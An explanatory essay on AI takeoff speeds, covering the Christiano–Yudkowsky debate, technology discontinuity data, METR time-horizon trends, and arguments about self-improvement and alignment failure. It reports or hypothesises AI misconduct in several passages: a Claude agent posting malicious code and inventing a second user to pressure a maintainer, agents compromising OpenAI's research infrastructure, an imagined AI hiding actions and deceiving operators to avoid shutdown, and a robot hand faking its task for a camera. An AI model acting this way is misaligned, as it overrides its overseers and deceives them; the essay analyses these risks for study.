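Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* proposed measuring takeoff by economic output instead of intelligence. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

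In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, output doubles in four years, which means it grows by about 19% a year. The world economy has been growing by 3% or 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years, so his slow takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that this is much faster than any mainstream view predicts, and suggests that comparing both men's views with the mainstream would be more useful than comparing them with each other.

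His main argument has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will probably have built one that does it slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with nearly the same effect on growth and military power.
3. So the world will have changed enormously by the time the best AI arrives.

He supported this with an economic argument. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world and made enormous profits in the meantime, and investors rarely pass up such an opportunity.

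Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021, in a conversation that Christiano and colleagues later published. He accepted that an earlier, slightly worse system nearly always exists, but not that it has nearly the same effect. He pointed out that an hour before Fermi's reactor reached the threshold, it was almost a working reactor but produced hardly any power. He also noted that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

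He also imagined an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has a strong reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't. Once it can hide everything, it can misbehave without being caught. Christiano answered that if some AI could take off in a day, an AI from years earlier could have taken off in a month, and so would have done it first. This answers a claim about how fast an AI can improve itself, but it works less well against the example of hiding, where a small gain in ability causes a large change in behaviour and the company might see only smooth progress on its tests.

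### Chimpanzees

The best evidence for a jump is still the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had already used against Hanson.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or engineering. An ability that nothing selects for can change very quickly as a side effect of something else. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

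Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains could also build nuclear reactors. Since natural selection had added only a modest number of genes, he reasoned, there must be small changes that make a mind more capable in many subjects at once. AI developers might come across such a change too. He complained that Christiano had found a reason to set aside the one relevant case and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress, without saying what the curve for AI would look like or why.

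One reader of the 2018 essay raised a harder comparison, between von Neumann and other people, whose brains were about the same size as his but who were far worse at producing technology. Christiano conceded that his argument was somewhat weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting people for technical skill. For fun, he compared the gap with running, where someone four standard deviations above average is about 50% faster. Cars had taken roughly eight years to make each 50% gain in the land speed record. If computing improves ten times as fast as cars did, an AI would go from ordinary human ability to von Neumann's in about ten months. He decided the analogy wasn't very good, partly because it seemed to undermine his own point.

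Christiano's reply shows that the human case doesn't make a jump in AI likely, though Yudkowsky's shows that one is possible. But Christiano's reply is also awkward for his own position, because if abilities that nobody selects for are the ones that jump, the dangerous abilities may be less predictable than the useful ones. Developers train AIs to write code and answer questions, not to deceive people or seize power.

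### A missing ingredient

A jump might also come from one crucial idea, which Christiano called "secret sauce". He thought such ideas had been uncommon in history, and that AI had depended on them even less than other technologies had. When Christiano asked for examples, Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

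Christiano accepted that a single project can suddenly start working when someone tells its programmers the trick they were missing. As in his objection about Go, he thought this rarely happens to the best project in a crowded field. He expected the field of AI to become very crowded, with total investment in the trillions of dollars, before anyone could build something that ended the world.

Yudkowsky answered that the money might be going to the wrong projects. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on transport. The world could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI while the prototype that mattered was built outside the heavily funded projects, with no competitors. He accepted that AGI might come from those projects, but he objected to treating this as the default.

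Progress has been gradual so far. The most capable AIs of 2026 come from the companies that spend the most, and they descend from language models that were general from early on but not very good. Christiano had expected generality to arrive this way, because developers would accept a slow or expensive system if it was general. Yudkowsky found that plausible in 2021, but pointed out that an AI that was weak when it first became general might not stay weak for long once someone gave it a hundred times more computing power.

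### The threshold again

Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback doesn't work this way, since multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different results. He thought the mediocre AI might come a month or an hour before the great one.

Christiano tried to work out how fast AI would be progressing when it overtakes people. If AI makes AI research twice as productive, the machines are contributing about as much as the people are, so progress should be about twice as fast as people could manage alone, not thousands of times as fast. He asked why AI would have to be able to double its abilities in ten seconds before it overtook people, since it could overtake them once it was about as fast as they were.

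He expected the first doubling to take about a year, and illustrated how the doublings might then speed up with a sequence of 12, 6 and 3 months. If that pattern continued, all the doublings together would take less than two years. In the growth model, this requires that ideas get no harder to find, so it is near the fast end of what forecasters consider.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to say when machines had matched people. He also asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper held everything up. Christiano granted that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in research for a long time and then suddenly changed their minds.

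In 2022, commenting on an essay by Soares, Christiano went further and wrote that *k* is already above 1 long before takeoff. On this view, crossing the threshold isn't an event at all, because the rounds are long and progress accelerates gradually. Forecasters can then estimate the speed of takeoff from the speed of research that people do today. (In the growth model this requires *r* above 1, which the estimates leave uncertain.)

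Christiano also saw no reason to expect AI to be far better at AI research than at everything else. Yudkowsky had once expected that advantage to come from a "codic cortex", a built-in sense for code, which nobody built. Christiano guessed that AI would surpass people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before surpassing them at AI research, though he called the numbers made up.

Soares replied that his own view didn't particularly depend on self-improvement. He thought the threshold that mattered might be whichever one humans had crossed and chimpanzees hadn't. He guessed that he, Yudkowsky, or both had previously confused this with the threshold for self-improvement, and he apologised. The concession was significant because the original argument for a fast takeoff was about a program rewriting itself. Without that, most of the case for a jump has to rest on the comparison between humans and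 chimpanzees.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group substantially updated in 2020, looked at how often progress in other technologies had jumped suddenly. The researchers collected inventions that might have caused a jump, from their own knowledge, online searches and readers' suggestions. For each one they chose something measurable, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data. They ended up with 38 trends.

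They measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it.

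They found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
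| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

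In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) put the average rate of jumps at about 0.1% a year for each trend. This is a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends. That share may be a better guide for AI than the annual rate, since AI could make more progress in the next few years than bridges made in centuries.

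Some of the details support Christiano. Features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship, jumped far more often than other measures. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two jumps between them, neither large. This fits his claim that whatever people work on directly improves more smoothly, although six trends are not many. The two AI trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years, though the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

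The Atlantic flight is better evidence for Yudkowsky. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it could have crossed an ocean, it would have been only about six years' worth of progress ahead of the ocean liners. Aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the ships. Speed and range had both improved step by step, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by 351 years' worth of progress. An AI could similarly improve for years at each part of a job and then suddenly be able to do the whole job when it gains the last skill it needs. Grace thought that someone watching the right trends could have predicted at least one such jump, the arrival of the intercontinental missile.

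The size of a jump also depends on which trend the researchers assumed. Ship sizes had been growing faster and faster before the *Great Eastern*. If that acceleration was the real trend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

### Predictions and a bet

In 2021 Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to say what he expected to see before the end of the world. Yudkowsky made few predictions, because his confident views were about what happens after AI has become very powerful. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. This makes his view hard to test, so most of the predictions that can be checked are Christiano's.

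He was right that coding assistants would go from nearly useless to very useful through a long series of better versions, and that investment in AI would rise rapidly. But he underestimated how much money coding assistants would make. He suggested that Codex might start at under $10 million a year and double every year, which would make it worth at most about $320 million by 2026. Coding assistants now earn many times that. He also expected competition to erode the high prices Nvidia charged for its AI chips, and Nvidia's shares to fall behind those of companies such as the chipmaker TSMC. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose much faster than TSMC's. This matters because his wider argument relies on competitors catching up with whoever is ahead.

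The two men found one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had done it. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

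Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned one bit of credit, enough to double the odds on his view relative to Christiano's. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had said in advance that losing might move his own estimate of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That shift seems generous to Yudkowsky because, as Christiano pointed out, few people had been investing in mathematical AI and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The last step was also fast but not sudden, since an AI had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before gold.

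### Longer and longer tasks

By 2026, AI was a very crowded field, and its progress followed a trend. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, which is how long human experts take to do the software tasks that the AI completes about half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded in early March that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

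By AI Impacts' method, that step was worth about eight months of progress at the old rate, so it came roughly half a year early, far short of a ten-year jump. But ten years is a strange standard for AI, because that much progress at the old rate would multiply the time horizon several hundred thousand times. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a whole career would need only eleven doublings, or about six years of progress. If an AI did that overnight, many people would call it a hard takeoff, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

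In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the eleven doublings from a week-long task to a career-long one would take a little over three years, without any sudden jump.

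Progress was much less impressive on work that nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If good judgement is the last skill that AI research needs, it could play the same role as range did for aeroplanes.

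Other researchers have checked the measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Whether progress looks sudden or smooth thus depends partly on the scale used.

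The record so far looks like a smooth trend that has become steeper. This fits Christiano's view that the rate of progress would change fairly quickly once AI contributed about as much as people did. The record doesn't rule out a later jump. In AI Impacts' data, 15 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

### Gradual and dangerous

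Christiano never thought gradual progress would be safe. He wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff would give people time to experiment and governments time to react, but that it would last only a few years and people "could easily drop the ball". He also agreed with a reader that a slow takeoff brings problems of its own, since a safe AI might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use.

In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, Shivaune Field (2026) reports that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant a world in which AIs decide what happens. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that anyone who tried to stop them in that world would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

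His example was the kind of warning that gradual progress is supposed to provide. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable. Developers could see this behaviour before anyone had built a superintelligence, but they can't learn how to prevent it in a more capable AI just by seeing it.

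A few days later, in an interview published by Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He wanted companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise they might be unable to slow down later.

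These numbers are hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 prediction. World output is still growing by only a few per cent a year, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled it within twelve months, there would have been no four-year doubling first. By Christiano's definition that would be a fast takeoff, even if AI had improved smoothly throughout. In 2021, Yudkowsky had asked him whether his prediction would change if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that some of his important assumptions would then have failed, and he wouldn't have much confidence in the prediction.

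## Deep learning in place of a designed seed AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about AIs that companies train, which differ greatly from the seed AI that the Singularity Institute had expected. A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next word of a text, calculate how a slight change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjust all the weights accordingly. After an enormous number of repetitions, the program can translate or write code, though nobody gave it rules for either. *Deep learning* is this method applied to networks with many layers.

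Yudkowsky had expected that the makers of the first powerful AI would understand it. Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, describe the idea as a "simple, small, clean AI" that would take over the work of improving itself. They write that no approach to AI worked very well in 2003, and that it was therefore reasonable to think researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Yudkowsky's 2002 design, which had five levels and many specialised parts, looks small only beside a modern network.

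| | Seed AI | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its abilities | Designers build the parts | Training adjusts the weights |
| What its makers understand | How the parts fit together | The training method, but little of what the weights do |
| How it improves | It rewrites its own code | Developers train it further or train a successor |
| What a large improvement needs | Insight and some testing | Chips, data, electricity, and weeks or months |
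| Where its goals are | In a part of the design that it can read | Somewhere in the weights |

### How a network could improve itself

A language model can read its own source code, but this helps it much less than it would help a seed AI. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the model's skills are stored in its weights. To get better at proving theorems by editing those weights, the model would have to know which of the billions to change and what else each change would affect, which its developers don't know either.

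The model can instead work on the program that trains networks, which people write in ordinary code. But an AI that finds a better training method gains nothing until somebody trains a network with it, whereas a seed AI that found a faster way to search its memory could install it and think faster a minute later. The largest training runs also cost far more than the couple of million dollars Yudkowsky once set aside for renting a supercomputer.

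*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time taken by one trip around this loop the *generation time*, and finds that growth can head for infinity at a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. For example, if the first generation takes 90 days and each one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many generations fit into 900 days. If no training run can take less than ten days, growth can't become infinite by a definite date, but it can still be very fast. At most about 36 generations would fit into a year, which at a gain of 10% per generation is roughly a thirtyfold improvement every year.

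Some improvements also take less time than a full training run, such as giving an existing model extra training in mathematics or connecting it to better tools. Once developers have trained a network, they can run thousands of copies of it at once, all working on the next network. Deep learning therefore makes the loop slower than Yudkowsky imagined, but it allows many more copies to work on each improvement.

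Deep learning also makes it harder for an AI to preserve its goals. A seed AI could in principle read its successor's goals before switching it on, but a neural network that trains a successor, like a human developer, can't be sure what goals the training will produce. *AI will not want to self-improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI may therefore have reason not to build a better successor. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier* answers that once AIs are intelligent enough to build better successors, their makers will have them do it. That is a good answer as long as people are in charge. An AI's reluctance would matter only if it could refuse, or could do the work badly without anyone noticing.

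### Why the institute stressed self-improvement

If the first powerful AIs are networks that can't easily rewrite themselves, the years MIRI spent studying self-improvement may look like a mistake. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this criticism with Yudkowsky in 2021, and Soares had heard it from several other people by the time he and Bensinger wrote their essay.

Soares answered that the critics had forgotten whom MIRI was arguing with. When he joined the field in 2013 or 2014, many people still said AGI was impossible or could never exceed humans by much. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to continue at its old pace even after AIs could do research, and Hanson thought human power came from culture, which no single machine could surpass. Soares said the argument from recursive self-improvement was meant to show, against all these views, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would far surpass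 humans, whether or not the first one was a seed AI.

He accepted a different criticism, that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. As he remembers it, MIRI began to take deep learning much more seriously in 2013, and at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 he still put the chance that it would lead all the way to AGI at between 10% and 40%. He credits Shane Legg with better predictions. In Soares's view, Yudkowsky was surprised both that people gained very little understanding of intelligence and that they found methods that produced a lot of it anyway.

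One reader replied beneath the essay that this history omits the important fact that the institute had intended to build a seed AI itself. The reply quotes the institute's website from about 2006, which sought funding for a project to create "recursively self-improving AI". It also quotes a 2011 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In the transcript, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky pictured a small team going down to the basement with some deep new insights and coming back with an AI able to reprogram itself.

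The early documents clearly support the reply. In the announcement of its tax-exempt status, carried in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax exempt status*, the Singularity Institute described its long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching the 'seed AI'" that would become the first AI beyond human level. According to Timelines, the mission in its tax filings, to create a self-improving AI, did not change until 2007. Yudkowsky's research followed the same idea. On his website, he dismissed everything he had written up to 2002 as obsolete, but his next programme was a formal theory of how a mind could precisely modify itself, including the part that does the modifying.

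Soares's account fits the later years better. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) opens with self-improvement as a reason to expect an intelligence explosion, which is how he says the idea was used. He also never denied that a seed AI had been Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning. But the group spent its first years planning to build such a program and was still working on the mathematics of self-modification in 2013, so its interest in self-improvement went beyond answering sceptics.

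Soares also claims too much when he says that later events vindicated the argument. His example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also surpassed people without redesigning itself. This shows that machines can surpass people by another route, but not that they would have done so through self-improvement.

### Many services and no single self-improver

Three years before Soares's essay, the nanotechnology pioneer Drexler, then working at the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a different picture of self-improvement. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that AI could speed up AI research without any program rewriting itself. Research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Separate AI programs, which Drexler called services, could take over these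 jobs one at a time. A better testing service would help people develop a better design service, which would help with other jobs in turn, so the system of people and programs as a whole would improve itself. He called this model *comprehensive AI services*.

Drexler's argument relies on a distinction between learning and competence. He asks readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that blocks new long-term memories. She can no longer learn, but anyone who saw her solve a problem would still call her intelligent. In people the two abilities nearly always go together, but software developers routinely separate them. They train a program, test it, and release a version that stays the same until they replace it. A translation service could contain extensive knowledge of history and psychology and still do nothing except translate text.

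Drexler called the automation of research "the most direct path" to an intelligence explosion and saw no obvious limit to how fast it could go. But he rejected the assumption that the explosion would take place inside one agent that rewrites itself and acts in the world. He argued that services could do everything useful that such an agent could do, and that people could test each service before using it. Developers would therefore have little reason to build the agent.

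This last step is the weakest because it assumes that a collection of specialised programs is at least as easy to build and use as a single general one, and language models soon cast doubt on that. In a 2023 review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but that one language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build. He also conceded that people would probably build such agents even though services made them less valuable, but he still saw no good argument for preferring them.

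### Inside the laboratories

The way AI companies do research in 2026 resembles Drexler's model much more than it resembles a seed AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses the automation of research and engineering at the leading companies as its central example of a software feedback loop. The old definition of a seed AI was a program that rewrote itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* instead defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, a stage the company says it has not reached.

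At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, runs experiments and looks for faster ways to train small models. A separate Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Human review has become a bottleneck because engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, as one would expect from Thorstad's argument about partly automated processes.

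In one project, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared the results with each other. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

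At OpenAI, too, people still make most of the decisions. The company sorted its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI reported in September that all kinds of agent work had grown between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents had also become good at fixing broken research tools, and one team stopped holding office hours for puzzled colleagues.

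Drexler expected research services to be docile by default, and this part of his model fits less well. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and paused one important kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. Agents with access to the systems that build their successors can already interfere with that process without rewriting their own weights.

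The companies are also trying to reduce the human role that makes the comparison with Drexler so close. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose the next step in a piece of research. Its best model suggested a better step 64% of the time when a researcher had gone off course, but the models did better only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. If that judgement improves enough, one general model could do nearly every job that Drexler gave to separate services.

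### The sharp left turn

Deep learning left the old threshold argument without an obvious mechanism, because a network can't suddenly understand and rewrite its own code. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) describes a threshold that doesn't require this, called the *sharp left turn*. At this threshold, an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work far beyond the situations it trained on, but its *alignment*, the match between its goals and what its makers intended, fails to extend to those new situations.

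In his example, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains an AI in video games and simulations, where the AI learns to follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove it from the game, and give good answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes capable enough in physics, biotechnology and psychology to threaten the whole world. It still reasons well in the new situations, but it no longer accepts being switched off, and it deceives its operators when that helps it stay on.

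Soares gives two reasons to expect an AI's abilities to grow without a matching improvement in its goals. One is the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, and so produced hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but invented condoms and went on enjoying good food.

The other reason is that training teaches accurate thinking more readily than it teaches the goals an AI's makers had in mind. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so an AI that gets better at one tends to get better at others. Soares compares this to a well that minds slide into once they come close enough. Nothing comparable pulls an AI towards particular goals, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. By Omohundro's argument, an AI that has become good at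 planning will also see that being switched off would prevent it from achieving whatever it wants, which makes the problem worse.

Soares explains in a footnote that he isn't talking about recursive self-improvement, although it would be one way to produce the turn. This makes the idea compatible with deep learning, but also makes it depend heavily on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Christiano had already criticised.

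Other researchers claim the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. When humans began using contraception, evolution could correct them only over many generations, whereas developers can notice bad behaviour in a new situation and train against it. This advantage lasts only while developers can recognise the behaviour and the AI can't prevent the correction.

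One commenter on the review expected abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers would learn from each generation of models what to fix before the next. The commenter thought recursive self-improvement without human involvement could ruin this argument, and wanted it banned. The reply was that the absence of a sharp left turn so far is no reason to think there will never be one.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against Soares's view. He did not count good answers to moral questions, because an AI can know what people approve of without wanting to do it. He admitted that people who doubt his view are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. He wrote that a better scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he couldn't say in advance which thresholds.

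The claim that AI's abilities will jump suddenly is separate from the claim that alignment will fail. The steady trends in those abilities up to late 2026 are some evidence against a jump, but they are much weaker evidence about whether good behaviour will continue in new situations. The agents that attacked OpenAI's infrastructure are a reason for concern about that. If abilities spread gradually, though, such failures should appear while people can still stop the agents responsible, as OpenAI did.

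### Self-improvement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. On its website, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They think it fairly likely that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed. But they say their argument doesn't depend on this, only on AIs continuing to get better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

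Self-improvement is now one of several things that might cause a jump in AI capability. Others include better long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and greater size. If an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right, language models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, far more than the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. This growth brought large gains but has not yet produced an AI that can do everything people can, so size alone is a poor guide to where a threshold might be. Since nobody knows how close the thresholds are, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should act before AI matches humans at every mental task.

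The book's scenario reflects the change, as its imaginary AI, Sable, becomes dangerous before it has worked out how to make a more powerful successor that shares its goals. Salib likewise thinks that an AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking or gaining control of weapons, without improving itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares have also dropped the old idea that the most careful group should build the first system. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, they write that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win the race, because nobody knows how to make a modern AI do what its builders intend. They consider AI engineers less prepared than the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had safety manuals and a well-understood machine. Their argument rests on how little people understand neural networks, so it would apply even to a network that took twenty years to become superintelligent.

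But speed matters more to the book's argument than its website suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that making AI safe would normally take a lot of trial and error, and that there is no room for error with a superintelligence. If AI improves slowly, people can make many of their mistakes on weaker systems first.

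## How much of the early safety case depends on an explosion

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much of the case for AI safety would still hold if AI improved gradually. He wanted the field to grow, but he worried that people were giving money and changing careers because of arguments that few had checked. In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he traced those arguments to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a few shorter pieces, most of them written before the rise of deep learning. The interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) sets out his three main objections.

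### A brain in a box

Garfinkel read the classic arguments as starting from a world that AI has hardly changed, because it can do only narrow jobs. Then, within a month or even a day, somebody has a program about as capable as a person at nearly everything. He called this scenario the "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Yudkowsky, and could not remember any passage in *Superintelligence* that argued for it directly.

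In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), he also distinguished the arrival of such a program (*sudden emergence*) from a rapid rise in its abilities afterwards (*explosive aftermath*). Either could happen without the other, though people had often assumed that they go together.

Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would take over more tasks each year and individual programs would gradually become more general. The first AI able to do everything a person can might then already be far better than people at most things, and it would have many capable rivals. This weakens the case for one AI outgrowing the rest. A program that contributed more to AI research than all the others combined might well extend its lead, but it would already have needed a large jump to get that far ahead.

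If progress were gradual, people could anticipate problems, test remedies on weak systems, and use AI tools to check other AIs. They would also encounter mild versions of the dangerous failures first. Garfinkel's example was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object.

He put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%, and admitted that the number was somewhat made up. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that progress would eventually become radically faster. He also thought that if machines made human labour irrelevant within ten years, the change would have to be fairly sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a jump from progress that is smooth but very fast. Smooth progress at that speed would have fewer of the benefits of gradual progress, because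 a failure in one model is of little use as a warning if a far more capable model arrives a month later.

### Ability first, goals later

Garfinkel also doubted that researchers would build a powerful AI first and then have to find a good goal for it before a deadline. He accepted the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so he did not share the common view that an AI clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would know better. But he thought engineers were unlikely to accidentally build an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

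He argued that in practice, the work that makes a machine capable usually also gives it its goal. His main example was a robot that cleans houses. Its developers might reward it for removing dust, then find that in simulation it rips open cushions to reach the dust inside and throws away dusty valuables. No short formula can specify what to throw away, so the developers won't have a product until they find a better way to teach the robot what people want, perhaps by having it learn from their reactions. This kind of safety research is part of making the robot useful, so capable robots can't arrive long before it is done.

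Garfinkel described how this could still go wrong. Somebody might know that a system has terrible goals and run it anyway. The teaching methods might become good enough to make a product sellable but not safe. The harm done by an AI that plans cities might also be much harder to spot than a torn cushion.

Language models have since made the old picture, in which ability comes first, look more realistic. Developers first give a model broad knowledge and skill by training it to predict text, and only then train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. But as Garfinkel's argument implies, the models were awkward to use until they had this second round of training, so companies had a strong commercial reason to get better at it. They have less reason to correct faults that customers never see.

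### Most aeroplanes have a window open

Garfinkel's last objection was to arguments based on the range of possible goals. Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal has a use for more resources and a reason to avoid being switched off. Some writers concluded that the AI someone eventually builds would probably harm people, because most possible goals would lead a powerful AI to do so.

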